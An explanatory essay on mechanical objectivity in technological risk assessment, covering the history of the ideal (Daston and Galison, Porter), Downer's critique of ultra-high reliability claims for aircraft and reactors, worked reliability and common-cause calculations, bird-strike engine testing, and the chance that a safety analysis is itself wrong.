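# Mechanical objectivity in technological risk assessment and its critics

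## What mechanical objectivity means and where the ideal came from

Mechanical objectivity is the ideal of reaching results by fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgement. Everyone who applies the rules correctly should get the same answer, whatever their temperament, experience or stake in the outcome. Tax codes and standard tests of statistical significance are meant to work in roughly this way. Technological risk assessment is the work of estimating how likely a machine or installation is to fail and how much harm would follow. In this field, the ideal usually takes the form of a calculated figure, such as the yearly probability of a serious accident at a nuclear reactor.

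Historians of science named the ideal "mechanical objectivity" and have applied the term to pictures as well as numbers. Critics of the ideal in risk assessment, among them the sociologist John Downer, argue that governments and companies give some safety figures more authority than the evidence supports, especially where a single failure would be a disaster. They do not object to calculation itself. Whether they are right depends partly on what following a rule can achieve, which the history of the ideal helps to show.

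### Pictures without an interpreter

The historians Daston and Galison (1992) traced the ideal through scientific atlases in *The Image of Objectivity*. These atlases are volumes of large, careful illustrations, of organs, plants or constellations, that train everyone in a field to recognise the same objects. No two livers are quite alike, so an atlas maker has to decide which one to show. Eighteenth-century makers chose a typical specimen or composed an ideal one from several, and they considered the judgement this required their most valuable contribution. Daston and Galison call their standard "truth to nature".

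During the nineteenth century scientists lost that confidence. They began to fear that whoever picked the typical specimen would pick the one that suited a favourite theory, and they eventually feared this of themselves as much as of their illustrators. Walter Fitch, who drew plants for the leading British botanists, joked in 1869 that an artist who copied an odd orchid too faithfully might upset some expert's theory or abolish his pet genus. The remedy was to use machines such as cameras, which have no theories and do not get tired. The French physiologist E. J. Marey looked forward in 1878 to a science that would replace words with photographs and mechanically traced curves.

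In practice, mechanical methods still relied on human judgement. The anatomist Johannes Sobotta, preparing an atlas of microscopic anatomy in 1902, had photographs made as a check on his draughtsman. But he did not want to reproduce every accidental blemish, so for some figures he cut up photographs of two or three specimens and reassembled them into a mosaic for the draughtsman to match. He assured his readers that this left no possibility of "subjective alterations". Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, went further. He wanted an image of the typical violent criminal without an artist deciding what typical meant, so he exposed a single photographic plate to a series of portraits, letting the common features build up and the individual ones blur. He praised the result for its mechanical precision. But somebody first had to decide which men belonged in the series, and a viewer of the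 finished portrait could not see that judgement.

Sobotta and Galton wanted pictures that nobody had tampered with, which were not necessarily the pictures that most resembled their subjects. Many paintings of the time looked more like their subjects than early photographs did, if only because painters had colour. Scientists still prized photographs because the camera seemed to remove human intervention. As Daston and Galison put it, "Nonintervention, not verisimilitude, lay at the heart of mechanical objectivity." The gap between following an impersonal procedure and getting the world right was therefore present in the ideal from the start, before critics of risk assessment pointed to it.

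Mechanical objectivity is only one part of what people mean by "objective". According to Daston and Galison, the modern word combines several ideas with separate histories, including empirical reliability, correct procedure and emotional detachment. Someone who calls a safety figure objective may have shown only that the analysts followed the correct procedure, but a listener may conclude that the figure is empirically reliable.

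### Rules as an answer to distrust

Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the same ideal in offices and government agencies in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). His thesis, which he restates in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), is that people insist on impersonal rules where they distrust one another's discretion, whether inside a discipline or between the discipline and the public. He thinks the common view, that officials and social scientists quantify because they want to be like physicists, is at best half the explanation. He calls quantification a "technology of distance", meaning that a number can persuade people who have never met the person who produced it and have no particular reason to believe them.

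Close-knit groups of experts can manage without much mechanical objectivity. Porter's example is high-energy physics, where researchers know each other's competence and rely heavily on trust and on a feel for the work that they could not write down as rules. Their conclusions can still be objective in the sense that trained people who trust one another converge on them, which Porter calls disciplinary objectivity. But an outsider can check such a conclusion only by joining the group, and otherwise must take the group's word for it.

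Income tax shows why outsiders might not want to rely on experts' discretion. Nobody believes that a tax code is a formula for perfect justice. But Porter observes that if the state merely asked citizens to contribute their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and the good they had already done for society. The state could instead let "accountant-kings" decide what each household ought to pay. They might do a better job than the rules, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the state writes rules, tax accountants find the loopholes, and the state writes more rules.

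Two of Porter's historical cases suggest that a profession's freedom to use its own judgement depends on how much outsiders trust it. In the nineteenth century, outsiders pressed British actuaries, who work out what a life insurer must charge and keep in reserve to meet future claims, to spell out the criteria behind their decisions, and the authorities tried to introduce uniform standards. The actuaries successfully resisted, defending the skilled judgement of their craft. Their case shows that a profession with enough standing can work with numbers every day without submitting to numerical rules. American accountants tried a similar defence in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional interpretation. They largely lost, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities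 and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, from dictating everything to it. Porter attributes the defeat to the profession's weakness, since courts and regulators did not trust accountants to say what the numbers meant.

The second case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams, canals and flood defences. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, early in the twentieth century others usually accepted the Corps's economic figures on its authority alone. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not examine the figures closely. Then in 1936 a flood control act barred any flood-control project unless the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs, and federal spending on water projects grew enormously in the same years.

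As the money involved grew, the Corps faced more determined opponents. Electric utilities, which saw public dams as creeping socialism, told Congress that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its hydroelectric power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals for freight, made the engineers explain their sampling methods, traffic forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. The opponents won few of these fights, but each hearing made it harder for the Corps to answer critics by saying that its engineers knew best.

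Rivalry within the government did even more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits should have decided which agency got the job, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another one, officials began to establish uniform methods, under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts, and agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply them.

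In *Trust in Numbers*, an essay written twenty-five years after his book of the same name, Porter describes the engineers as reluctant converts to quantification who adopted the pose that planning was all a matter of calculation. Once they had said so in public, their opponents could hold them to it, and they had to turn makeshift sums into a formal method. This account is persuasive about how the rules became strict but much less informative about whether the resulting figures were any good, and Porter does not claim otherwise. He accepts that psychologists and sociologists also had sound scientific reasons for adopting statistics, and he says outright that modern methods of quantification are not "evil or false".

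Porter also sees a political benefit in rules. *The Greatest Number*, a published conversation between Porter, a historian, and Florin, a software developer, considers a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Porter says those officials may well respond to the suffering of people near them, but people seen as different will lose out, even if nobody bears them ill will. Under a fixed rule, nobody gets special treatment. "The ideal of rule-bound rigor enforces a kind of equality," he says. He would still let professional discretion temper the rules, but any critic of safety figures has to reckon with this argument. Without the required calculation, there may be nothing to go on but an engineer's or an official's word. The utilities and railroads could cross-examine the Corps only because it had committed itself to a method.

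### Agreement, audit and truth

The Kings River dispute also shows how easily people can mistake one virtue of a rule-bound result for another. A uniform method would have ended the quarrel by making both agencies produce the same number, but that number could still have been wrong. A rule-bound result can have at least three virtues. Agreement means that different people who apply the rule get the same result. Openness to audit means that an outsider can trace how they got it and catch mistakes or cheating. Truth means that the result matches the world.

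In an invented example, a town must decide how high to build a flood wall, and the law requires it to take the highest river level of the past fifty years and add one metre. The gauge book shows a peak of 4.2 metres, so the wall should be 5.2 metres high. Any two engineers would get the same answer, and because the gauge book is public, a suspicious taxpayer could check the readings and the arithmetic. But ten years ago the towns upstream paved over a large area of farmland, and rain that used to soak into the fields now runs straight into the river. The storm that once raised the river to 4.2 metres would now raise it to 5.6, and water would go over the wall. This would happen even though nobody had cheated or made an arithmetic error, because the rule depended on the river behaving as it had in the past.

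The same town also shows that the other properties can occur separately. If a sealed computer program replaced the public gauge book and printed 5.2 for everyone who asked, the engineers would still agree, but nobody could audit the result. A retired lock-keeper who has watched the river for decades might insist on six metres and be right, without being able to explain why. His neighbours could not reproduce or check his reasoning, and they would have no good way of telling him from a crank or from someone with a financial interest in that figure.

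Accountants, Porter notes, knew from experience that legal accounts can thoroughly mislead even a reader who goes through every line.

Audit can still help people find the truth. An open method lets people ask how old the gauge readings are, or what has changed upstream, much as the utilities asked about the daily swings in electricity demand. But a critic has to think of the right question, which is not in the gauge book. Experience can make up for some of that. Rivers rise fairly often, so a bad rule for flood walls will probably be exposed within a generation or so, with damage that a country can bear. It is harder to rely on experience when a failure should almost never happen and even one would be too many.

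### Downer and catastrophic technologies

Downer studies technologies of that kind. He teaches at the University of Bristol and works in science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how scientific and technical knowledge is made and accepted. STS researchers look at what scientists and engineers do, including the judgements and negotiations they tend to leave out of their final reports. Porter's history of the Corps is similar in spirit, but Porter mainly wants to know why officials came to rely on numbers, while Downer asks whether certain numbers are reliable enough for the ways societies use them.

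A catastrophic technology here means one whose failure would be so harmful that its safety must be established before use. Nuclear reactors are the standard example. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) also discusses jetliners, deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence. Makers of most products can sell them, see how they fail and improve them. With a reactor, the public wants assurance in advance, normally in the form of a statement about reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a pump that is very reliable in a dry basement may be worthless in a flooded one. The reliability demanded of catastrophic technologies is so high that engineers have to calculate it from tests and models before there is a long record of use.

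Downer argues that tests and models have inherent limits, so even the most rigorous assessment of a complex system may contain errors that nobody can detect. If so, the near-perfect reliability that such technologies require should be impossible, yet jetliners do appear to achieve it. Downer concludes that the official account of how aviation became so safe hides the practices responsible, and that those practices are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people suppose. On this view, success with aircraft is a poor reason for confidence in reactors. Downer (2017) drew this contrast earlier, in *The Aviation Paradox: Why We Can 'Know' Jetliners But Not Reactors*. He does not reject safety figures wholesale. *Regimes of Fractured Objectivity* describes the idea that institutions can render safety as objective fact as a "useful fiction" that serves tolerably well for most technologies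 but fails past a certain boundary.

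## How a one-in-a-billion reliability figure is calculated

When a manufacturer claims that a dangerous failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, the figure comes from calculation rather than a billion hours of observation. Engineers set a target, test components, combine the results in a model of the whole system and compare the total with the target. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but it is hard to know how parts fail together and how likely the analysts are to have missed something.

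### Setting the target

To certify a new airliner in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every "catastrophic failure condition" to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a condition as "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the working life of all the aircraft of that type. In numbers, this means an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less.

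The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of these came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore allowed Concorde's systems one such accident in ten million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion hours.

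The one-in-a-billion target applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic system failure about once in ten million hours. The FAA says its figures are for judging designs and are not accident-rate goals. Before any calculation, a design must also meet the rule that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the engineers believe it to be. Anything vital therefore needs some kind of backup.

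### What testing can show

A failure rate of one in a billion hours is impractical to check by running the system, since a billion hours is, as Downer points out, about 114,000 years. Even a billion hours without a failure would be fairly weak evidence. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). A system that fails once in a billion hours on average would therefore have a 37% chance of getting through a billion-hour test without failing, and one that fails twice as often would still have a 14% chance.

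To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no worse than r per hour, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/r. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but ten thousand copies running day and night would still need 34 years. A hundred copies running for one year would accumulate 876,000 hours. If none of them failed, the testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one per 290,000 hours. The target is about 3,400 times stricter. These figures hold only if the test resembles real use.

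### Combining the parts

Engineers get around the limit with redundancy, spare elements that can take over when others fail. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) traces the modern version to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was considering how to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer, which could make the system more reliable than any of its parts.

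Engineers soon found that redundancy also helped demonstrate reliability. Suppose a part has a probability of 0.0001 of failing during a one-hour flight. By the 3/r rule, 30,000 failure-free hours would support that number, and a hundred copies could log those hours in under two weeks. Now suppose the aircraft has two of these parts, either of which can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely, the probability of losing both is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. Testing the pair directly to the same standard would take 300 million hours. A third independent part would bring the figure down to one in a trillion, well below the FAA's target, without any extra testing.

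Real systems have many more parts and many ways to go wrong. For nuclear plants, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks accidents into chains of events and combines their probabilities into an overall figure. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) provides the usual definition of what such an analysis measures. It divides the question of risk into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each possible accident form a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets.

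An event tree is one way to list the scenarios. It starts with an initiating event, which disrupts the plant's normal operation, and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. In this invented example, a reactor loses outside electricity once every ten years on average. A diesel generator should then start, and if it does not, a steam-driven pump should keep the core cool until the power returns.

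| What happens after the power loss | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator starts | 0.1 × 0.98 | 0.098 | Safe |
| Generator fails, pump works | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.0019 | Safe |
| Generator fails, pump fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0001 | Core damage |

The tree gives one case of core damage in 10,000 years from this cause. A full assessment repeats this calculation for many other initiating events and adds up the results. To find the generator's 0.02, analysts may use a fault tree, in which they start with the failure and work back to the combinations of broken parts that could produce it. The pump's 0.05 has to be the probability that the pump fails when the generator has already failed. If a flood could disable both machines, the pump's ordinary failure rate would be too low.

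Nuclear engineers had previously used little of this. The foreword to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983) describes the previous two decades of safety rules as the product of a "subjective, deterministic framework". The new method was meant to replace some of that judgement with calculation. It can also show which equipment matters most. In an illustrative case from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, a fault cuts one cooling system's chance of supplying enough water in an emergency from 74% to 65%, but the calculated risk of core damage from that kind of emergency barely changes.

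### Comparing the total with the target

The FAA illustrates the last step with a two-and-a-half-hour flight in which any of seven combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophe. In one combination, a part that fails once in ten million hours breaks during the flight, while a second part is already broken without anyone knowing. The second part fails four times in a million hours and mechanics check it every thousand hours, so the FAA gives it a 0.004 probability of being broken. Multiplying that by the first part's probability of failing during the flight gives one in a billion per flight.

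The probabilities of all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, so the design meets the numerical target. It would still fail the FAA's review. For catastrophes that need only two failures, the FAA limits the probability of a hidden fault to one in a thousand, and the design's 0.004 is four times that. Another combination exceeds a separate limit on what may happen once a hidden fault is present. The FAA does not let a manufacturer use one very reliable part to make up for another that goes unchecked for a long time, even when the product of their failure probabilities is low enough.

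### When parts fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and small departures from independence have a large effect. Suppose that, for the two parts that each fail with probability 0.0001, 5% of failures come from a cause that disables both at once, such as a contaminated batch of oil. The probability of losing both to that cause is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.000005. Coincidental failures add almost nothing to this, so the joint probability is about 500 times higher than it would be for independent parts. Adding a third part would hardly help, because the same oil would disable it too.

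This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. To bring its contribution back down to one in a hundred million, the engineers would have to show that no more than one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause. By the same statistical reasoning, they would need to examine about 30,000 failures and find no shared causes. Since each part fails only once in 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures would take about 300 million hours of running, as long as testing the pair directly. Downer makes the general point, without these numbers, that trying to measure independence by testing brings back the limits that redundancy was supposed to overcome.

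Downer's opening case is a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean on 24 June 1982. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, and engineers considered even a single failure unlikely, so they treated the loss of all four as practically impossible. Airlines taught pilots that instruments showing a four-engine failure were probably wrong. But the aircraft had flown into a cloud of volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. According to Downer, nobody had considered volcanic ash. The aircraft glided out of the cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

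Using different designs for the main part and its backup is a partial remedy. Identical designs can fail together, as they did on the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, when a number too large for the guidance software shut down the main computer and its backup within milliseconds of each other. Experiments suggest that differently designed backups are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if the parts were fully independent. The designers may have had similar training, and the parts usually have to work in the same surroundings. Downer observes that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine designed to swallow 4-pound birds. Maintenance can also introduce the same fault into several parts. On one Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all three engines and left the seals out of the oil lines on every one.

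A failure in one part can also damage others. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and although the other two engines still provided plenty of thrust, shrapnel cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. Downer uses an imaginary, deliberately unreliable aircraft to explain why adding backups can then increase the risk. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one engine is enough to stay airborne, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four it rises to 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine. Boeing made a similar argument for giving its 777 two engines, though its engines were much more reliable.

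Backups also need a mechanism to detect the failure and switch over. That mechanism can fail too, and backing it up would require another mechanism to manage the pair. Manufacturers can end this regress by giving the job to a pilot. Regulators assess the crew separately from the machine, so the calculation for the machine can end there, whether or not the aircraft is any safer. Pilots can also make mistakes, as in 1989, when the crew of a British Midland 737 responded to the failure of one engine by shutting down the other and crashed near Kegworth in England. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. The analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the required action does not overload them.

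Downer regards redundancy as indispensable, but he objects to treating the multiplied figure as a measurement, because it depends on quantities such as independence and isolation that nobody can measure precisely enough.

### How engineers allow for shared causes

Engineers can answer part of this criticism, because their methods no longer take independence for granted. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one fire could destroy two backups, losing both counts as a single failure, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies. Manufacturers must look for equipment installed too close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and design or maintenance mistakes that could affect several parts.

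In nuclear PRA, analysts also estimate the remaining risk of shared-cause failure. The simplest models use the kind of calculation above, assigning a fraction of failures, often called the beta factor, to shared causes. This is standard practice, and the training course in the NRC's *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016) includes a module on common-cause failure. Analysts can also give a range when they are unsure of an input. If the shared fraction in the example could be from 1% to 10%, the probability of losing both parts lies between about one in a million and one in 100,000. Kaplan and Garrick likewise extended their definition of risk to include uncertainty and the completeness of the list of scenarios.

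The inputs to the calculation come from several sources. The FAA prefers to base component failure rates on the service history of the same or similar parts in similar conditions. It wants the steady rate in the middle of a part's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. For outside conditions, it publishes accepted values, such as a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight for a cargo fire. Many of these values come from studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Analysts estimate common-cause failures by counting past cases in which several parts failed together. Because such cases are rare, they pool records from many sites and judge which cases apply to the design they are assessing.

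Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The FAA lists two probabilities that a flight will need a stall warning: one in a hundred, from in-service observation, and four in a million, from the Dutch research. They differ by a factor of 2,500. For some conditions, such as icing worse than the aircraft's certification covers, the FAA has no accepted figure, and a manufacturer who wants to use a probability below 1 must justify it. The FAA admits that data on component failures are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates, and tells manufacturers to allow for this conservatively. It adds that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

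The charge that engineers naively multiply small numbers together is therefore unfair to those who follow this guidance. A shared fraction taken from past records even covers some causes that nobody had thought of, since the records include surprises, but only at the rate at which they have occurred so far. Before 1982, a count of airliner engine failures would have given little indication that volcanic ash could stop four engines at once. An uncertainty range has the same weakness, because it covers doubt about a model's inputs but not scenarios that the model leaves out.

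### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a careful analysis may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The probability that people actually care about is

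P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand probability if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise original calculation would barely change the total, and neither would a reported risk of one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal article, gives the more extreme example of a physicist who said in a talk that the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, were below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that any human argument has so small a chance of being wrong.

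Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on the guess that one analysis in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug administrations involved a dosing error. Neither is much like an aircraft certification, which many people check over several years. Their closer examples come from physics. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, leading experts who knew what was at stake, predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

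The other input, the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, is even harder to estimate, and an activity can be safe even if the analysis of it is flawed. An American particle collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions were harmless, but no one could have survived to observe the opposite result. After correcting the argument, the researchers still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

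A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when the analysis is flawed is also rather pessimistic for an airliner, if the figure is per flight hour. By the 3/r rule, 3,000 trouble-free hours of flight testing would make so bad a design unlikely. But a flaw that caused one disaster in 100,000 hours would probably get through those tests. With that rate and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed analysis, the formula gives a risk of about 1.1 in a hundred million per hour, still eleven times the FAA's target. The exact result depends heavily on guesses. But anyone defending the original one-in-a-billion figure would have to argue that such a flaw is much rarer than one in a thousand, or much less harmful than assumed here, and the safety calculation contains no evidence for either claim.

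A reported risk of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal of room for it to be higher. The objection that a mistake could just as well have made the reported risk too high is therefore weak here, though it would be a good objection to applying the formula to a risk of 30%. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument could be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that people should take the report at face value and a 10% chance that they should use one in a million instead, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

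They do not think this makes small risks unknowable. Analysts can reduce the chance of error by having other people repeat the calculation or by finding a separate argument for the same conclusion. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider took the second approach. It argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones would probably carry an electric charge, so their danger would be visible elsewhere in the universe, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars ruled out a rapid disaster on Earth. Separate arguments help most when they are independent, because analysts who share data, training or a theory can make the same mistake for the same reason.

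## Why tests cannot certify extreme reliability

Reliability calculations start from tests, and test conditions are never quite the same as the conditions of use. When engineers run a pump in a laboratory to learn how it will perform in a power station, someone has to decide which differences between the two places matter. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding this correctly the problem of relevance.

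### An endless list of differences

*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) argues that a safety test has to reproduce real use except for the part that could hurt someone, which is why test pilots fly new aircraft without passengers. Engineers therefore list the factors that could affect the result and try to reproduce them, but they can control only so many, and the list of factors that might conceivably matter is endless. An engine on a test frame differs slightly from an engine on a wing, and *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer 2009) points out that a white engine differs slightly from a blue one.

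Most engineers would ignore the paint, and they would almost certainly be right. But the belief that paint makes no difference is itself a theory about engines, and engineers run tests to check such theories. They could check this one by testing engines of both colours, but that test would have unexamined differences of its own. Eventually they have to stop testing and rely on their judgement about which differences to ignore.

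Downer's example of a bad omission concerns a genetically modified bacterium from the late 1990s. A German company had altered a common microbe to turn farm waste into ethanol and fertiliser. Researchers at Oregon State University added the leftover sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil where wheat was growing. The wheat died within two weeks because the bacteria interacted with other organisms in the soil. According to Elaine Ingham, the lead researcher, the US Environmental Protection Agency had missed the danger because its first tests used sterile soil, which contains no such organisms. Ingham later withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, and she conceded that her fears of worldwide crop damage went beyond what she had observed. Downer still thinks she was right about the problem with sterile soil.

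### Firing birds into jet engines

Before the FAA certifies a new jet engine, the manufacturer must show that it can swallow birds. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to maximum climbing speed and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon at 200 knots (230 miles per hour), roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing. When Downer described the tests in 2009, engineers fired a single four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight birds weighing one and a half pounds each, and a volley of sixteen three-ounce birds.

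The engine may stop working after the single large bird, but it must not disintegrate, catch fire or throw pieces of blade through its casing, and the operator must be able to shut it down. After the smaller birds, it must keep running for at least five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its power. Somebody still has to interpret the result. If two birds hit the same blade and the engine fails, the FAA may decide that the hit was unrepresentative. An engine that survives can still fail the test if the birds missed the points they were meant to hit.

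The FAA prefers freshly killed birds because a frozen bird may still contain bits of ice if it is not fully thawed, and it dries out if it is thawed too long. Manufacturers do not always follow this preference. According to Discover's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, Now It's Just a Plane*, General Electric fired four thawed geese at the engine for Boeing's 787.

The FAA specifies the weight of the test birds rather than their species. Manufacturers often use chickens because they are cheap and easy to get, although engines rarely ingest chickens in service. Birds of equal weight can differ in shape and density, which affects how much of the bird each blade must cut through. After an engine on one of its aircraft ingested a cormorant in 2004, American Airlines explained the heavy damage by saying that cormorants are chunkier and have more bones than a "looser, watery bird".

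Engineers, pilots and regulators have argued about most of the other choices too. Sixteen small birds may be a poor substitute for a flock, since one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. Critics also say that the cannon should fire the birds at 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the blade, which the Airline Pilots Association calls an unproven assumption. The FAA adopted its revised rule in 2007 without changes, despite objections from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The NTSB said that some flocking birds weigh more than eight pounds, and it objected to the use of reduced take-off thrust in the tests because pilots can select full thrust.

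In January 2009 an Airbus A320 flew into Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost most of their power, and the crew ditched in the Hudson River without any deaths. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2025), the accident led the industry and regulators from the United States and Europe to re-examine the bird-ingestion tests for engines. Aerospace Testing International's *FAA proposes new engine test for bird ingestion* describes one gap in these tests. Manufacturers had to show that the fan blades at the front of the engine could withstand a bird strike, but not that the core behind them would keep working after ingesting a medium-sized bird at the lower fan speeds of climb or landing. The FAA (2023) added a test for this fourteen years after the ditching.

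Nobody had promised that an engine would survive a flock of geese, and Downer himself doubts that an efficient engine ever could, so the Hudson ditching does not prove that the tests gave a false result. He says that the FAA has good arguments for most of its choices, that airliners routinely ingest birds without trouble, and that an occasional ditching is probably acceptable in exchange for cheap air travel. But a pass shows only that a particular engine withstood a particular set of birds. To derive a failure rate from a pass, an analyst would have to know which birds engines meet, how often, and which differences from the test matter.

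### What the missile engineers thought

People who run a test may trust it less than people who only hear the result. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers who tested American ballistic missiles. Downer reports that the engineers privately doubted that successful test flights showed how the missiles would perform in a war, because they knew how many special arrangements and assumptions had gone into each flight. Sociologists have found a similar pattern elsewhere, with outsiders tending to be less sceptical than the engineers because they never see the uncertain steps behind a result.

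These doubts do not show that the missiles would have missed. Engineers can be too pessimistic about their own work, and no nuclear war has tested the missiles' accuracy. But a minister or general who has seen only a list of successful launches may be confident simply because nobody has mentioned the assumptions.

### Does the argument need finitism?

Downer bases his general case on finitism, the view that no finite set of past cases or rules fully determines how to judge the next case. Suppose an engine has swallowed a hundred four-pound chickens and now meets a four-pound cormorant. Whether the cormorant counts as the same kind of case depends on whether shape and density matter, which cannot be determined from the hundred chickens. Engineers could write a rule about which birds count as alike, but they would still have to judge whether the rule suited the next bird.

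The idea owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and the sociologist David Bloor used it in the 1970s to argue that logic and experiment never completely determine scientific beliefs. Finitists can accept that there is a fact about what the engine will do, but they think people can reach it only through perceptions and theories that might be mistaken. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, adds that this does not make all claims equally good or imply that anything is better than careful engineering.

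He concludes that some accidents must result from beliefs that were well founded but false. He also concludes that tests and models cannot establish ultra-high reliability, on the order of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because they would have to be almost perfect to do so.

Downer argues that some accidents must come from well-founded beliefs, because false beliefs cause some accidents and even the best beliefs are uncertain. This does not strictly follow, since both premises could be true even if every accident came from a careless belief. That would take extraordinary luck, given how many well-founded beliefs the world's machinery relies on, so he is very probably right. But his argument does not show how common accidents from well-founded beliefs are.

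Finitism alone also does not show that tests cannot certify extreme reliability. It applies to every belief, including the belief that a stone bridge will hold a pedestrian, and people still cross stone bridges. It implies that some doubt always remains, but not whether that doubt is one in ten or one in a trillion, and one in a trillion would not worry a regulator.

Ord and colleagues point out that a small chance of a flawed analysis can outweigh a tiny calculated risk. Gwern writes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that even mathematicians publish and accept proofs with serious gaps, although the conclusions usually turn out to be true.

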